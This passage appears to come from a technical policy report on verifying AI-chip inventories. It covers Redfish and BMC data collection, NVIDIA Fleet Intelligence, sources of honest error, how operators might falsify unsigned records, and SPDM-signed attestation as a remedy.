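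The Model field is less reliable for this purpose. In NVIDIA's GPU sample, it contains "Generic Ampere", which names a generation of GPUs rather than a product. The example in Lenovo's *GET*, a page on the Redfish request for GPU data, has no Model field. It includes the part number 1BB3-895-A1, but a program without a lookup table could tell only that the part is an NVIDIA GPU.

An operator can compare a GPU's firmware version, such as 86.04.55.00.01 in Lenovo's example, with the version it has approved. Cisco's update program does this by printing the running version next to the version in the update package and marking whether the component needs an update. An auditor could also use the firmware version to check whether a GPU has a particular security fix.

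Neither field identifies the owner or the site. A GPU keeps the same serial number, part number and firmware version if a company sells it to a buyer in another country who installs it without changing the firmware. Only a separate record of the sale would show the transfer.

The number of firmware entries does not give a GPU count either, because the entries cover other components too. Cisco's example has 70, including the BMC and network adapters. NVIDIA's B300 guide shows 66, but NVIDIA probably copied that sample from its guide for the older DGX H100. The two samples have the same total and the same version tag on the reply, although NVIDIA lists twelve updatable power supplies for the B300 and six for the H100. Both guides also use a single update target, HGX_0, for every component on the GPU tray, so counting that target as a GPU would give one accelerator instead of eight.

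### Differences between manufacturers

The published examples use different paths and fields for the same kind of hardware:

| Manufacturer | Path to an accelerator | What the example provides |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX B300 | Systems/HGX_Baseboard_0/Processors/GPU_SXM_1 | Power data at this path; the separate serial-number guide uses Assembly |
| Lenovo | Systems/1/Processors/GPU1 | Serial number, part number and firmware version, but no UUID, Model or Status |
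| Supermicro | Chassis/1/PCIeDevices/GPU1 | A path, but no sample reply for the GPU |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Systems/system/Processors/OAM_4 | Serial number, UUID and Status, but no part number, Model or firmware version |

The table shows what the documentation contains, and a real server may provide more. For example, Supermicro's *Device Management* gives only the path for a GPU, but its network-card example includes fields for the serial number, part number, model and firmware version. That example uses version 1.4.0 of PCIeDevice, which predates the standard link to a Processor. If a server using that version listed the same GPU as both a PCIeDevice and a Processor, a collector might have to match the two entries by serial number.

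Raineri and Ramachandran illustrate the problem with two imaginary vendors. Vendor A, like NVIDIA and Cisco, lists the GPUs under a separate system for the accelerator board. Vendor B, like Lenovo, lists them beside the CPUs under the main system. Raineri and Ramachandran recommend Vendor B's arrangement for processors and memory, but the accelerator board and its modules keep their own entries under Chassis, with links that show which contains which. DMTF has published this advice as DSP2090, but servers with the older arrangement will keep it until their manufacturers update the BMC's software.

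A collector that works with any manufacturer's servers should therefore follow links from the service root instead of relying on fixed paths. It also has to translate the values it finds:

- Intel's "Accelerator" and Lenovo's "GPU" both belong in the count, while "CPU" and "Core" do not.
- NVIDIA's guide gives the manufacturer as "NVIDIA" and Lenovo gives it as "NVIDIA Corporation". The collector has to store one name for both, because the registry may need the name to tell apart identical serial numbers from two manufacturers.
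- Serial numbers must remain text. Lenovo's example is 0320117104864, and a spreadsheet that treated it as a number would drop the first zero.
- A missing serial number may be null, as in a network-card example from openUBMC, an empty text in Supermicro's, or the words "Unspecified Serial Number" in NVIDIA's *System Processor*.

The collector should also keep the original reply and the path it came from. If two lists later disagree about a GPU, someone can check whether the server returned different data or the collector translated the same data in two ways.

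## How fleets collect the records and where honest data go wrong

A Redfish query lists the hardware in one server at one moment. An operator with 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 1,250 BMCs to query, and its technicians keep replacing parts. Operators therefore use software that repeats the query across the fleet and compares the results with a list of what they own.

### The collection loop

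The software first needs the BMCs' network addresses. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* cover Infra Controller, a program that prepares servers for use and manages their hardware. To discover servers, it needs compatible BMCs, a management network with address ranges the operator has set up in advance, and a DHCP server, which gives each device an address when it connects. According to NVIDIA, operators can also create records called ExpectedMachine in bulk. The name suggests a list of servers that should be present. Discovery needs such a list because a network search finds only the BMCs that respond.

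The software then logs in and collects the data. The procedure described earlier took 15 requests per server after login, or 18,750 for the whole fleet. That is a light load once a day, but collecting every minute would take 27 million requests a day. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024), which covers monitoring at German supercomputing centers, recommends choosing the interval based on how often the data change and the expected volume. Serial numbers change only when somebody replaces a part, so collecting them daily is usually enough.

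Redfish also offers event subscriptions, in which the software gives the BMC an address and the BMC sends a message there when something happens, such as a part failing. This is faster than waiting for the next day's query. But a message can get lost if the receiving program is down, so an operator that relies on events still needs a full collection from time to time.

Next, the software translates the replies into common names and units. The German centers have no common interface for everything they monitor. Redfish is spreading, but older protocols such as IPMI are still widespread, and so are other protocols for cooling and power equipment. After translation, the software saves a snapshot, the full list with the date and time of collection.

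Finally, it compares the snapshot with the asset database, where the operator records its purchases and their locations. A GPU that is only in the snapshot may be a new purchase that nobody has entered. One that is only in the database may be in a server that is switched off, on its way to a repair center, or in storage as a spare. If both list the GPU but in different servers, a technician has probably moved it.

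*Big Data Strategies for Data Center Infrastructure Management* (2015) describes most of this loop at two computing clusters more than 100 miles apart. Scheduled scripts collected data from the clusters' servers, including the software image each ran, and stored it in a database. Another program compared the data with a baseline file of the inventory and expected configuration, which staff edited when they added or removed equipment. The whole process took 11.9 seconds.

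That system used scripts instead of Redfish, but laboratories have also long used BMCs. In 2003, Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, had a BMC in every worker server of its clusters for particle-physics calculations, according to *Tools and Techniques for Managing Clusters for SciDAC Lattice QCD at Fermilab*. Staff wrote their own program to query the BMCs over the network with IPMI. They valued having inventory data available even if the main processors or the operating system did not work.

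### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, optional monitoring software for data-center operators. It became generally available in May 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) offers it free to owners and operators of its data-center GPUs and to cloud tenants.

Fleet Intelligence collects its data through a small program, called an agent, that the customer installs in each server's operating system, rather than through the BMC. The agent reads data from the GPUs using other NVIDIA software and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The customer views the data in a web portal. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects, and says that the agent cannot change a server's configuration.

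According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects each GPU's serial number, UUID, product name, memory size, position in the server and version of VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NVIDIA says it collects the serial number for warranty, returns and inventory. The agent also collects the server's name, its driver version and its private and public network addresses. It does this once per machine and again when something changes.

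The list has no serial number for the server itself. It has a UUID for the "physical or virtual machine". A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and several can share one server. NVIDIA's sample data seem to come from a virtual machine, since the disk is a "QEMU HARDDISK" with the serial number "drive-ua-disk-3", and QEMU is a program that simulates hardware. Anyone who counts servers from these data could be counting virtual machines instead.

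The two methods have different gaps:

| | BMC and Redfish | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the software runs | On the BMC | In the server's operating system |
| If the server is off | The BMC still responds, but parts may be missing | No new data |
| Server's own serial number | Usually available | Not on NVIDIA's list |
| Parts covered | Also power supplies, fans and boards | Mainly GPUs, CPUs, disks and network connections |
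| Who receives the data | The operator | NVIDIA and the customer |

An operator that uses both the agent and the BMC can compare their records. If a GPU fails so badly that the operating system can no longer communicate with it, the agent will probably leave it out, while the BMC may still list it. But if both report the same wrong serial number because that number is stored in the GPU's memory, the comparison will not reveal the error.

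Customers choose which servers to include. To enroll one, an administrator runs a command with a token from NVIDIA's portal, and the server appears in the inventory after one to five minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. The administrator can then assign it to a "compute zone", such as a data center, a state or a country. Until then, its zone is "Unassigned". If the customer moves the server and nobody changes the zone, the inventory will still show the old location. Release 1.9 of Fleet Intelligence also has other location fields, according to its release notes.

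A server can be missing for technical reasons too. Before enrollment, the agent checks for a supported GPU, a recent enough driver and other software, and by default it does not enroll a server that fails. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, lists five supported GPU generations, beginning with Ampere. The May 2026 announcement lists only the three newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so an owner of older A100 GPUs would have to try enrolling them to find out whether they are supported.

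The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. A registry that follows a chip for longer would need its own copies of the inventory, which customers can download as a spreadsheet file.

Fleet Intelligence is becoming part of export control. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on November 30 that NVIDIA will require it of neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. NVIDIA said that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that it would continue to inspect customers' sites. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported a narrower requirement for cloud providers in Southeast Asia that want to become official NVIDIA partners.

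Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA as saying the purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles American export controls. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start or how it will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A tool that operators could install to find overheating GPUs will therefore supply evidence to the government, and ordinary mistakes in its data will matter more.

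### Missing and stale values

GPUs can be missing from a Dell server's inventory when the server is off, because its BMC, called iDRAC, does not then list the board that carries NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* says that this is by design and affects three server models. Dell wrote the notice because firmware updates fail when the update program can't find the board in the inventory. The remedy is to switch the server on.

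When a server is off, its BMC still works and sends the inventory program a normal reply that omits the GPU board, with no error message. If the program compared this reply with the previous day's, it would wrongly report the board as removed. The program should therefore record whether the server was on, and query the BMC again later if it was off.

A BMC also needs time to complete its list after it starts. According to NVIDIA's *System Inventory*, the full firmware list takes six to eight seconds to appear on BlueField-2, a network card with its own processors and BMC, and two seconds on BlueField-3. A daily query will rarely fall into such a short gap. But if an operator updates all its BMCs overnight and collects the inventory as soon as they restart, it could get incomplete lists from many of them.

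Other gaps last longer. BlueField's BMC stores a copy of the processor data it gets from the card's startup firmware. NVIDIA warns that after a factory reset of the BMC, this copy may be missing until the card next restarts. If the server is in the middle of a long computation, that restart could be weeks away.

The placeholder "Unspecified Serial Number" comes from the same page's sample entry for a BlueField processor that is enabled and in good health. If 128 cards all returned this text, a program that removed duplicates by serial number would count them as one card. The BlueField processor is a CPU, but the same error would occur with GPUs. The entry also gives a web address as the manufacturer's name, and its part number begins with "OPN:", which would make a search for the exact part number fail.

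These values come from documentation, so they do not show how often such entries occur in real fleets. Some blank fields may only be placeholders, including the serial number in Supermicro's sample, which belongs to a network card whose state is "Disabled".

Sometimes collecting the records causes the gap. NVIDIA lists a fault in BlueField's BMC that occurs when monitoring software queries Redfish repeatedly over a long period and sends the username and password with every request. The BMC fails to free some of its memory each time and eventually loses its network connection. Querying more often to get fresher data would make this happen sooner. In a separate fault, error files fill the BMC's storage and crash its entity-manager service, which helps keep track of the server's hardware. On the collecting side, NVIDIA has fixed a fault in Infra Controller that prevented the program's health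 monitor from rediscovering equipment.

New hardware can have incomplete records. *nvidia-pcm* (2026) describes a program that reads a server's FRU data when the BMC starts and chooses the right settings for that model. The program has to handle incomplete data because manufacturers may not have settled the FRU data when they first test a new board. An operator that receives early test units could have these incomplete records in its database.

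An inventory program should therefore distinguish between a GPU that is absent and one whose status it doesn't know:

| What the program receives | Possible honest cause | What it should save |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The BMC has crashed or lost its connection | Unknown, with the date of the last good reply |
| A reply without the GPU board | The server is off, or the BMC has just started | Unknown, until a query with the server on |
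| A GPU with no serial number or a placeholder | The BMC has no value for the field | GPU present, identity unknown |
| An entry with the state "Absent" | The socket is empty | No GPU in this position |

If the program saved all four as "missing", the operator could not tell an empty socket from a crashed BMC a month later.

### Replacement

A correct record also becomes wrong when somebody repairs the server. In the earlier example of eight GPUs, suppose the spare that the technician put into the fifth position, EX000977, replaced EX000105. The server still has the same serial number and eight GPUs, but until someone updates the asset database, EX000105 is a phantom chip and EX000977 is an omitted one.

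The reverse happens if a technician moves eight working GPUs into a replacement server. The GPUs keep their serial numbers, but the server has a new one. The database therefore needs separate records for servers and GPUs, with the dates each GPU entered and left each server.

How often this happens depends on the replacement rate, which NVIDIA's documentation for Fleet Intelligence does not give. Failure counts are not a good substitute, because some faults go away after a restart, and a technician may replace a whole module to remove one bad GPU. The table therefore uses assumed rates for a fleet of 10,000 GPUs. The last column also assumes that staff take 14 days to update the database after each replacement.

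| Assumed yearly replacement rate | Replacements per year | Per week | Positions with an outdated serial number on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 3% | 300 | 6 | 12 |
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 19 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 19 | 38 |

The last column is the number of replacements per year multiplied by 14/365. At 5 percent, the database would list about 19 GPUs that had been removed and omit their replacements. If the operator updated the database only once a year, up to 500 positions would be wrong by year's end.

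Spares add to the difference. A GPU in a storage room has no BMC to report it, so an operator with 10,000 installed GPUs and 200 spares would have only the 10,000 in its Redfish records. A spare first appears in those records when a technician installs it, although the operator may have owned it for a year.

NVIDIA could probably calculate a real replacement rate for part of the market. It receives serial numbers from more than 100,000 GPUs, so it could count how often a machine reports a new number in place of an old one. It would have to distinguish repairs from operators moving GPUs between servers, and its warranty records would help.

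### How to measure the error rate

No operator or manufacturer appears to have published a measured error rate for BMC inventories of AI servers. Dell's and NVIDIA's notices show that errors occur, but not what share of records they affect.

An operator could measure the rate by choosing servers at random, taking a snapshot, and having someone open each server the same day to read the GPU labels. Running NVIDIA's nvidia-smi program would be quicker, but it also reads the number electronically and so could repeat the same error. The operator should choose the servers from a floor plan or by walking the aisles, because the database may lack some of them. Because people also misread labels, a second person should reread some of the labels without seeing the first results.

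The operator would then count wrong serial numbers, missing GPUs and extra entries separately, and trace each error to its source. If the BMC's original reply was right and the database is wrong, the collection software or the paperwork caused the error. If the BMC's reply was already wrong, better software later in the pipeline won't fix it.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 1 percent of records were wrong and the errors were independent, a sample of 300 GPUs would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a clean sample of that size would be good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. However, errors often affect a whole server, as when a GPU board disappears from the list. The operator would then need a clean sample of 300 servers, with 2,400 GPUs, to support the same conclusion, and someone would have to open all 300 servers.

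## What unsigned records prove when the operator controls the equipment

An honest operator wants an accurate count, so it can measure the error rate in its records by opening a random sample of servers. An authority that receives the same records remotely must also consider that the operator may have changed them on purpose, since the operator owns almost every machine they passed through.

Suppose an export-control office receives a spreadsheet with a row for GPU EX000105. That serial number started in memory on the GPU or its board, and someone could have changed it in six places on the way:

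| Place | Who could change the record there | What a remote reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored identity data | The manufacturer, a repair center, or anyone the device allows to write | A mismatch with the manufacturer's own list |
| Internal bus | Someone who alters the server's hardware or a controller that relays the data | Accidental damage, through the checksum |
| BMC firmware | Whoever installs software on the BMC | An unexpected version number, if the BMC reports it truthfully |
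| Redfish service | Whoever controls the BMC or its certificate | An unfamiliar certificate |
| Collector | The operator's programmers and database administrators | A conflict with the BMC's original replies, if the operator kept them |
| Exported file | Anyone who can edit it | A conflict with an earlier copy |

The office sees only the exported file. A false value that enters at the top of the table passes through every later stage unchanged, even if they all work correctly.

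### Stored data and the write command

Manufacturers write a part's identity data at the factory, but there are honest reasons to change some of it later, such as adding an operator's own asset tag. DMTF's *FRU Data Model / Schema* (2022), an early proposal for the current standards, listed updates in the field as a goal.

Version 2.0.0 of DSP0257 has two commands for changing FRU data. DMTF lists WriteFRUDataItem, which changes a single value, as mandatory. SetFRURecordTable, which writes table data, is optional. A device that doesn't support it reports a maximum table size of zero.

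Some GPUs may not let their owners change the serial number, because the standard requires the command but doesn't list the fields that must accept a new value. A manufacturer could lock the serial number at the factory and allow changes only to the asset tag, or it could allow changes to both. DMTF's *FRU Format and Data Transfer* (2024) uses the asset tag as its example of a field that can be changed. The read-only standard FRU file in DSP0257 also includes the serial number but not the asset tag. That suggests DMTF thinks of the serial number as fixed, though no rule requires this.

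The reply to a write contains only a code for success or failure. A later read returns only the current value, not the previous value, the date of the change or who made it, so a remote reader can't tell a factory serial number from one that somebody entered last week. To rule out a change, the reader would need to know how that GPU model handles writes. DSP0257 doesn't specify this for GPUs that report their identity through NVIDIA's own messages.

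### Checksums and signatures

The CRC-32 checksum on an identity table catches accidental damage but not forgery. For example, a simpler checksum might add up the digits, giving 15 for "SN12345". If electrical noise turns the 5 into a 7, the digits add up to 17 and the BMC detects the mismatch. But a person who deliberately changes the 5 to a 7 can also change the checksum to 17, so the BMC detects no error.

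CRC-32 is much better at catching accidental corruption than forgery. It has 2³² possible values, so randomly garbled data have about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching the checksum. But a forger can compute a matching checksum for altered data, because DMTF publishes the formula and the calculation uses no secret.

A digital signature depends on a private key that the signer keeps secret. The signer uses it to sign a hash of the record and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Someone who changes the serial number but lacks the private key can't produce a valid signature for the new record. A certificate links the public key to a name, such as the manufacturer's.

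A signature can also protect a record after the BMC passes it on. The BMC checks the CRC-32 when the table arrives, but then publishes the serial number through Redfish without that checksum. A manufacturer's signature could stay with the record into the spreadsheet, where the export-control office could check it without trusting the BMC, the collector or the person who exported the file.

A signed record remains valid when somebody copies it, so it can't show that the GPU it describes is in the server. Showing that requires attestation, in which the device signs a fresh statement with a key stored inside it. A signature over a whole record also becomes invalid after any legitimate change, such as a new asset tag, unless the signer signs the record again.

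### The signature in DMTF's 2024 draft

DMTF's *FRU Format and Access Proposal* (August 2024) would add a signature to stored identity data. Its draft layout for DSP0220, the storage standard, gives each file in the record a two-byte certificate identifier and a field for an "integrity check or validation signature". An additional file, numbered 0, contains a signature over the entire record. The draft doesn't specify who would sign or where a reader would get the certificate.

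The published standard has no certificate field or signature. In version 1.0.1, which DMTF dated September 2025, each file has a four-byte field for an optional CRC-32 checksum. The diagram reuses sample values from the draft, now under the heading "CRC-32 Hash".

Version 1.0.0 probably no longer included the signature, because the change log for 1.0.1 lists only clarifications and small corrections. DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0220* gives May 19, 2025 as the release date of version 1.0.0.

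DMTF does not appear to have published a reason. Neither its October 2024 call for public comments nor its *Newsletter June 2025* (2025), which announced the finished standards, mentions the signature. The draft did include a notice that it was a work in progress and could change.

A manufacturer could still add its own signature. DSP0220 allows any organization to define a FRU file with its own format, so NVIDIA or the Open Compute Project could define one that holds signed identity data. The BMC and the collector would then need software that passes the file on unchanged.

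### BMC firmware and encrypted connections

The BMC converts a device's replies into Redfish documents, so whoever controls the BMC's software controls what those documents contain. Ordinary BMC software adds values of its own, such as the manufacturer's name that OpenBMC enters for each GPU, and a remote reader can't tell these values from the GPU's replies.

Redfish's rule that a processor's SerialNumber is read-only gives no protection when the operator controls the equipment. The rule prevents a program that logs in through Redfish from changing the number, but it does not restrict the software that writes the document.

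A server maker can design a BMC to accept only firmware the maker has signed, which makes unauthorized changes harder. The authority would need to know which of the operator's servers have this restriction and whether it is active. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts modified firmware among the realistic options for a commercial cheat if a device's startup checks are weak. High-end accelerators such as the H100 already have signed firmware and related protections. But Ansari notes, citing a RAND report, that these features were designed to protect cloud customers who share hardware and do not protect the GPU from physical attack.

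An outsider who exploits a security flaw in a BMC could also change its inventory records without the operator's knowledge. A false record alone therefore does not prove that the operator lied.

Redfish software normally connects to the BMC over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that web browsers also use. The BMC presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. This shows that the holder of that key sent the reply and that nobody changed it in transit. But if the BMC has a false serial number, HTTPS delivers that number unchanged.

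What a certificate proves also depends on who installed it. If the operator did, the authority can check that the same key holder replies every month, but it has only the operator's word that this endpoint is the BMC of, say, server 12. A certificate that the manufacturer installed at the factory would be better evidence of which hardware replied, but it still wouldn't show that the reply was true.

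*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) states that a verifier needs uncompromised software and hardware to run its software checks securely. An encrypted connection to the operator's BMC provides neither.

### The collector and the exported file

Collection software translates and cleans up the BMC's replies, so a difference between a reply and the database is not in itself a sign of fraud. The original replies can help explain the difference, but they are stored on the operator's computers, so the operator could alter them too.

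Inventory records are somewhat harder to falsify when an outside party collects them. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence sends GPU data to a service that NVIDIA runs, so a customer can't quietly edit the stored copy. An authority would have to get the data from NVIDIA, because a customer could edit a downloaded spreadsheet before forwarding it. But the program that collects the data still runs on the customer's server.

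The operator could sign the exported file with its own key. The signature would prove who submitted the file and that nobody had changed it since it was signed, which would make it harder for the operator to disown a false entry.

An authority can also stop an operator from rewriting old records by collecting a snapshot of its inventory every day, or only a hash of the snapshot if the operator doesn't want to hand over the whole inventory. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a year of daily hashes comes to less than 12 kilobytes. If the authority decides in June to audit a day in March, the operator has to produce a snapshot that matches the hash it sent in March. It can't substitute a new version, although the original may already have been false.

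### Three false statements and three operators

An inventory with no phantom or omitted chips can still be false if it misdescribes a chip, for example by listing it as a less capable model that falls under looser export rules.

How much unsigned records help depends on the operator as well as the statement. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. For inventories, it is more useful to compare these three:

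- A careless operator has nothing to hide but doesn't keep its list up to date.
- A commercially motivated operator lies if it expects to gain more than it risks.
- A state-backed operator has its government's help, and the government may also control some of the companies that supply other evidence.

| False statement | Careless | Commercially motivated | State-backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom chip | Strong help: a new collection shows that the GPU no longer appears, provided the server is on | Some help: the operator has to maintain entries for an absent GPU, and outside records may contradict them | Little help, unless a source outside the state's control contradicts the entry |
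| Omitted chip | Good help if its BMC is connected, none if the GPU is in storage | Little help: a server that nobody connects leaves no entry to examine | Almost none |
| Misdescribed chip | Strong help: the part number or memory size contradicts the declared model | Some help: several fields have to agree with one another and with the purchase | Little help, unless the manufacturer's records are independent |

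The table is a judgment from the hops above, since nobody appears to have measured detection rates for these cases.

The records work well in the first column because a careless operator's equipment still returns true data. If someone enters a B300 in the asset database as an older model with less memory, the next collection will reveal the mistake by showing 288 gigabytes and the B300's part number. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a similar distinction when discussing limits on how many chips may be connected. It suggests that management software may be the easiest solution for "a friendly actor", because such software already shows operators how their clusters are set up.

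Ansari gives some reason for optimism about hardware protections against state-backed operators. A state laboratory can open and modify individual chips, but doing this to thousands of them would be prohibitively expensive. The same argument doesn't apply to unsigned inventories, because records can be changed in software, and falsifying a thousand need not cost much more than falsifying one.

### What a false inventory has to survive

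Governments already rely on what companies report about themselves. According to Ansari, neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to verify the computing power that AI developers report. A list of serial numbers gives an authority much more to check than a single self-reported total.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry in which owners declare their chips and locations as highly feasible within a year. Such a registry would begin with the owners' claims, so its value depends on how hard it is to maintain a false claim.

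A false inventory becomes harder to maintain over time. In the earlier example, the operator of a 1,024-GPU cluster sold a server and left its eight GPUs on the list. If the authority receives a daily inventory, the operator has to make 2,920 false entries a year for those GPUs. The entries have to show new firmware versions when the operator updates the rest of the cluster, and over several years they should show some of the GPUs failing.

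A program can easily produce 2,920 entries, so their number alone isn't much of an obstacle to faking them. Checking for a plausible number of failures is a better test, but it only catches large lies. If an operator replaces 5 percent of its GPUs each year and replacements are independent, the chance that eight real GPUs all go a year without replacement is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent, so a record showing no replacements for the eight phantom GPUs would look normal. For 256 GPUs, the chance is 0.95²⁵⁶, or about one in 500,000, so an auditor would have good reason to question such a record. The operator could invent replacements, but each would need a serial number that also fits the manufacturer's records.

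Other sources can help check unsigned records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip manufacturers, distributors and server makers, so that authorities can compare declared clusters with deliveries. For international checks, it also proposes using electricity data and satellite and other remote observation.

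A sales record can contradict the inventory entry for a single GPU, at least until the GPU's first buyer resells it. Electricity data are much less precise. At 14.5 kilowatts each, 128 DGX B300 servers use about 1,856 kilowatts. The server that the operator sold accounts for less than 1 percent of that, so ordinary changes in workload could easily hide its absence.

The sources also have to be independent. A match between an operator's Redfish records and its asset database shows little, because the operator controls both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that a census of existing chips could achieve very high coverage from manufacturers' records and government registries, since a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. But it warns that governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction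 falsify records. A Chinese manufacturer's sales list would therefore be weak evidence about a secret Chinese data center, as would an American manufacturer's list about a secret American one.

An operator that falsifies its inventory also risks being exposed by its staff. Technicians use the inventory to find faulty GPUs, so listing a nonexistent server in the working database will eventually send someone to an empty space in a rack. The operator can avoid this by keeping a separate list for the authority, but any employee who sees both lists can report the difference. A lie about a third of a cluster would be hard to hide from the people who repair it, though a lie about one server may need only a few people to keep quiet.

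Finally, an authority can punish false statements if the law makes them an offense. To deter a company that thinks only about money, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the gain. If an operator could make $1 million from a diverted server and had a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $20 million. A better chance of detection lowers the necessary fine, and the threat of prison may matter more to an executive than the fine.

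Punishment also requires proof that the operator lied. Unsigned records make this hard to prove because the operator can blame errors on a software fault, a late database update or an intruder, and all three do happen. The authority has a stronger case if a named officer has to sign each declaration and confirm that the company checked it, because the officer can't then claim that nobody was responsible for the list.

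None of this deters an operator whose government ordered it to lie. Ansari argues that controls on states should aim to make cheating leave evidence, as nuclear inspections do, rather than make it impossible. Ansari lists inconsistencies in a registry as one possible form of evidence. With unsigned records, such an inconsistency can appear only if someone outside that government's reach holds a conflicting record.

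## What signed device evidence adds

An operator can change unsigned inventory records, but it can't forge an accelerator's signed attestation without the key inside the chip. It can still block or delay the attestation.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (DSP0274, 2025) defines how a device makes such a statement. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have adopted the SPDM specifications in their *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

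### A challenge and a signed reply

In SPDM, a requester sends questions and a responder answers them. Inside a server, the requester is often the BMC and the responder is a device such as a network card or GPU. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight SPDM commands that its devices support. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The requester sends GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, and the two sides agree on a version and on algorithms. NVIDIA's devices use SPDM 1.1, SHA-384 hashes and signatures based on the P-384 elliptic curve.
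2. The requester sends GET_DIGESTS to get a hash of each certificate chain on the device. If it doesn't already have the chain, it fetches it with GET_CERTIFICATE.
3. The requester sends GET_MEASUREMENTS with a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before, and asks for a signature.
4. The device returns its measurements, which are mostly hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs them together with the nonce.
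5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature, the nonce and the measurements.

The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old reply. Suppose an authority challenges a GPU on Monday and the operator sells it that night. On Tuesday the authority sends a new nonce. The operator still has Monday's signed reply, but it contains Monday's nonce, so the authority rejects it.

In a certificate chain, each certificate contains a key and a signature made with the key of the certificate above it. The top one, the root certificate, is signed with its own key. Anyone can make a root certificate, so the verifier must already have a genuine copy of the manufacturer's root certificate.

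*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces this process on NVIDIA's H100. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each GPU, and nobody can change it later. NVIDIA also signs a device identity certificate for the matching public key.

When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key, which signs the reports. The GPU supplies the two lowest of the chain's five certificates, for the attestation key and the device identity, and the driver supplies the other three. NVIDIA's verification program replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

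The program then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked, and requests the report. The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions. The program downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

### Carrying the evidence over Redfish

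Redfish has a resource for this evidence, called ComponentIntegrity. NVIDIA's GB200 systems show how it works in practice. They contain trays of NVSwitch chips, which connect GPUs to one another, and each tray has its own BMC. NVIDIA describes how an outside verifier gets signed measurements from that BMC:

1. The verifier logs in and requests /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity. It receives five links, for the BMC, the CPU, a programmable chip called an FPGA and two NVSwitch chips.
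2. It calls the action SPDMGetSignedMeasurements for one of them and supplies a nonce.
3. The BMC starts a background task and returns a link to it. The verifier requests this link until the task is complete.
4. The verifier downloads the signed measurements, and gets the certificate chain from a separate path.

The second step could have these contents, with an invented nonce:

```json
{
  "Nonce": "00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff",
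  "SlotId": 0,
  "MeasurementIndices": [255]
}
```

The nonce is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal digits, and in real use it has to be random. Slot 0 contains NVIDIA's certificate chain, and the value 255 requests all measurements.

The reply reaches the authority through the operator's BMC, but the BMC can't change the signed part without invalidating the signature. It can still change everything around it. DMTF's *ComponentIntegrity.v1_4_0*, the 2026 schema, includes both kinds of data:

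| Field | Content | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| SignedMeasurements | The SPDM messages with the device's signature | The device's key |
| Certificate | A link to the certificate chain | The maker's signatures on the certificates |
| VerificationStatus | Whether the component's identity passed verification | Nothing outside the BMC |
| TargetComponentURI | Which component the evidence is about | Nothing outside the BMC |
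| LastUpdated | Date and time of the last update | Nothing outside the BMC |

An authority should therefore ignore VerificationStatus and check the signature on its own computer. It should also compare the device keys in the replies. Suppose an operator removes the fifth GPU from an eight-GPU server and programs the BMC to have the fourth GPU answer for both. All eight signatures are valid, but two replies have the same device key, so the authority knows only seven GPUs answered.

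The authority must also choose the nonce itself, because DMTF's schema makes the nonce optional and the BMC generates one if the client leaves it out. A dishonest BMC could then return last month's reply with last month's nonce. HPE's documentation for a storage controller shows requests both with and without a nonce.

The operator can also turn off signed measurements for a component, because clients can change the ComponentIntegrityEnabled setting. When it is false, the BMC must reject requests for those measurements. The authority would then have no proof for that component, though it would know the proof is missing.

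Support in BMC software is still developing. OpenBMC has a design in which a background program exchanges SPDM messages with the devices and the web server publishes the results. The design document refers to an experimental version.

### A device key instead of a serial number

A registry lists GPUs by serial number, so it matters whether the GPU signs that number. NVIDIA's current accelerators do not appear to do so. The GPU proves that it has a particular key, and NVIDIA would have to tell the registry which serial number belongs to that key.

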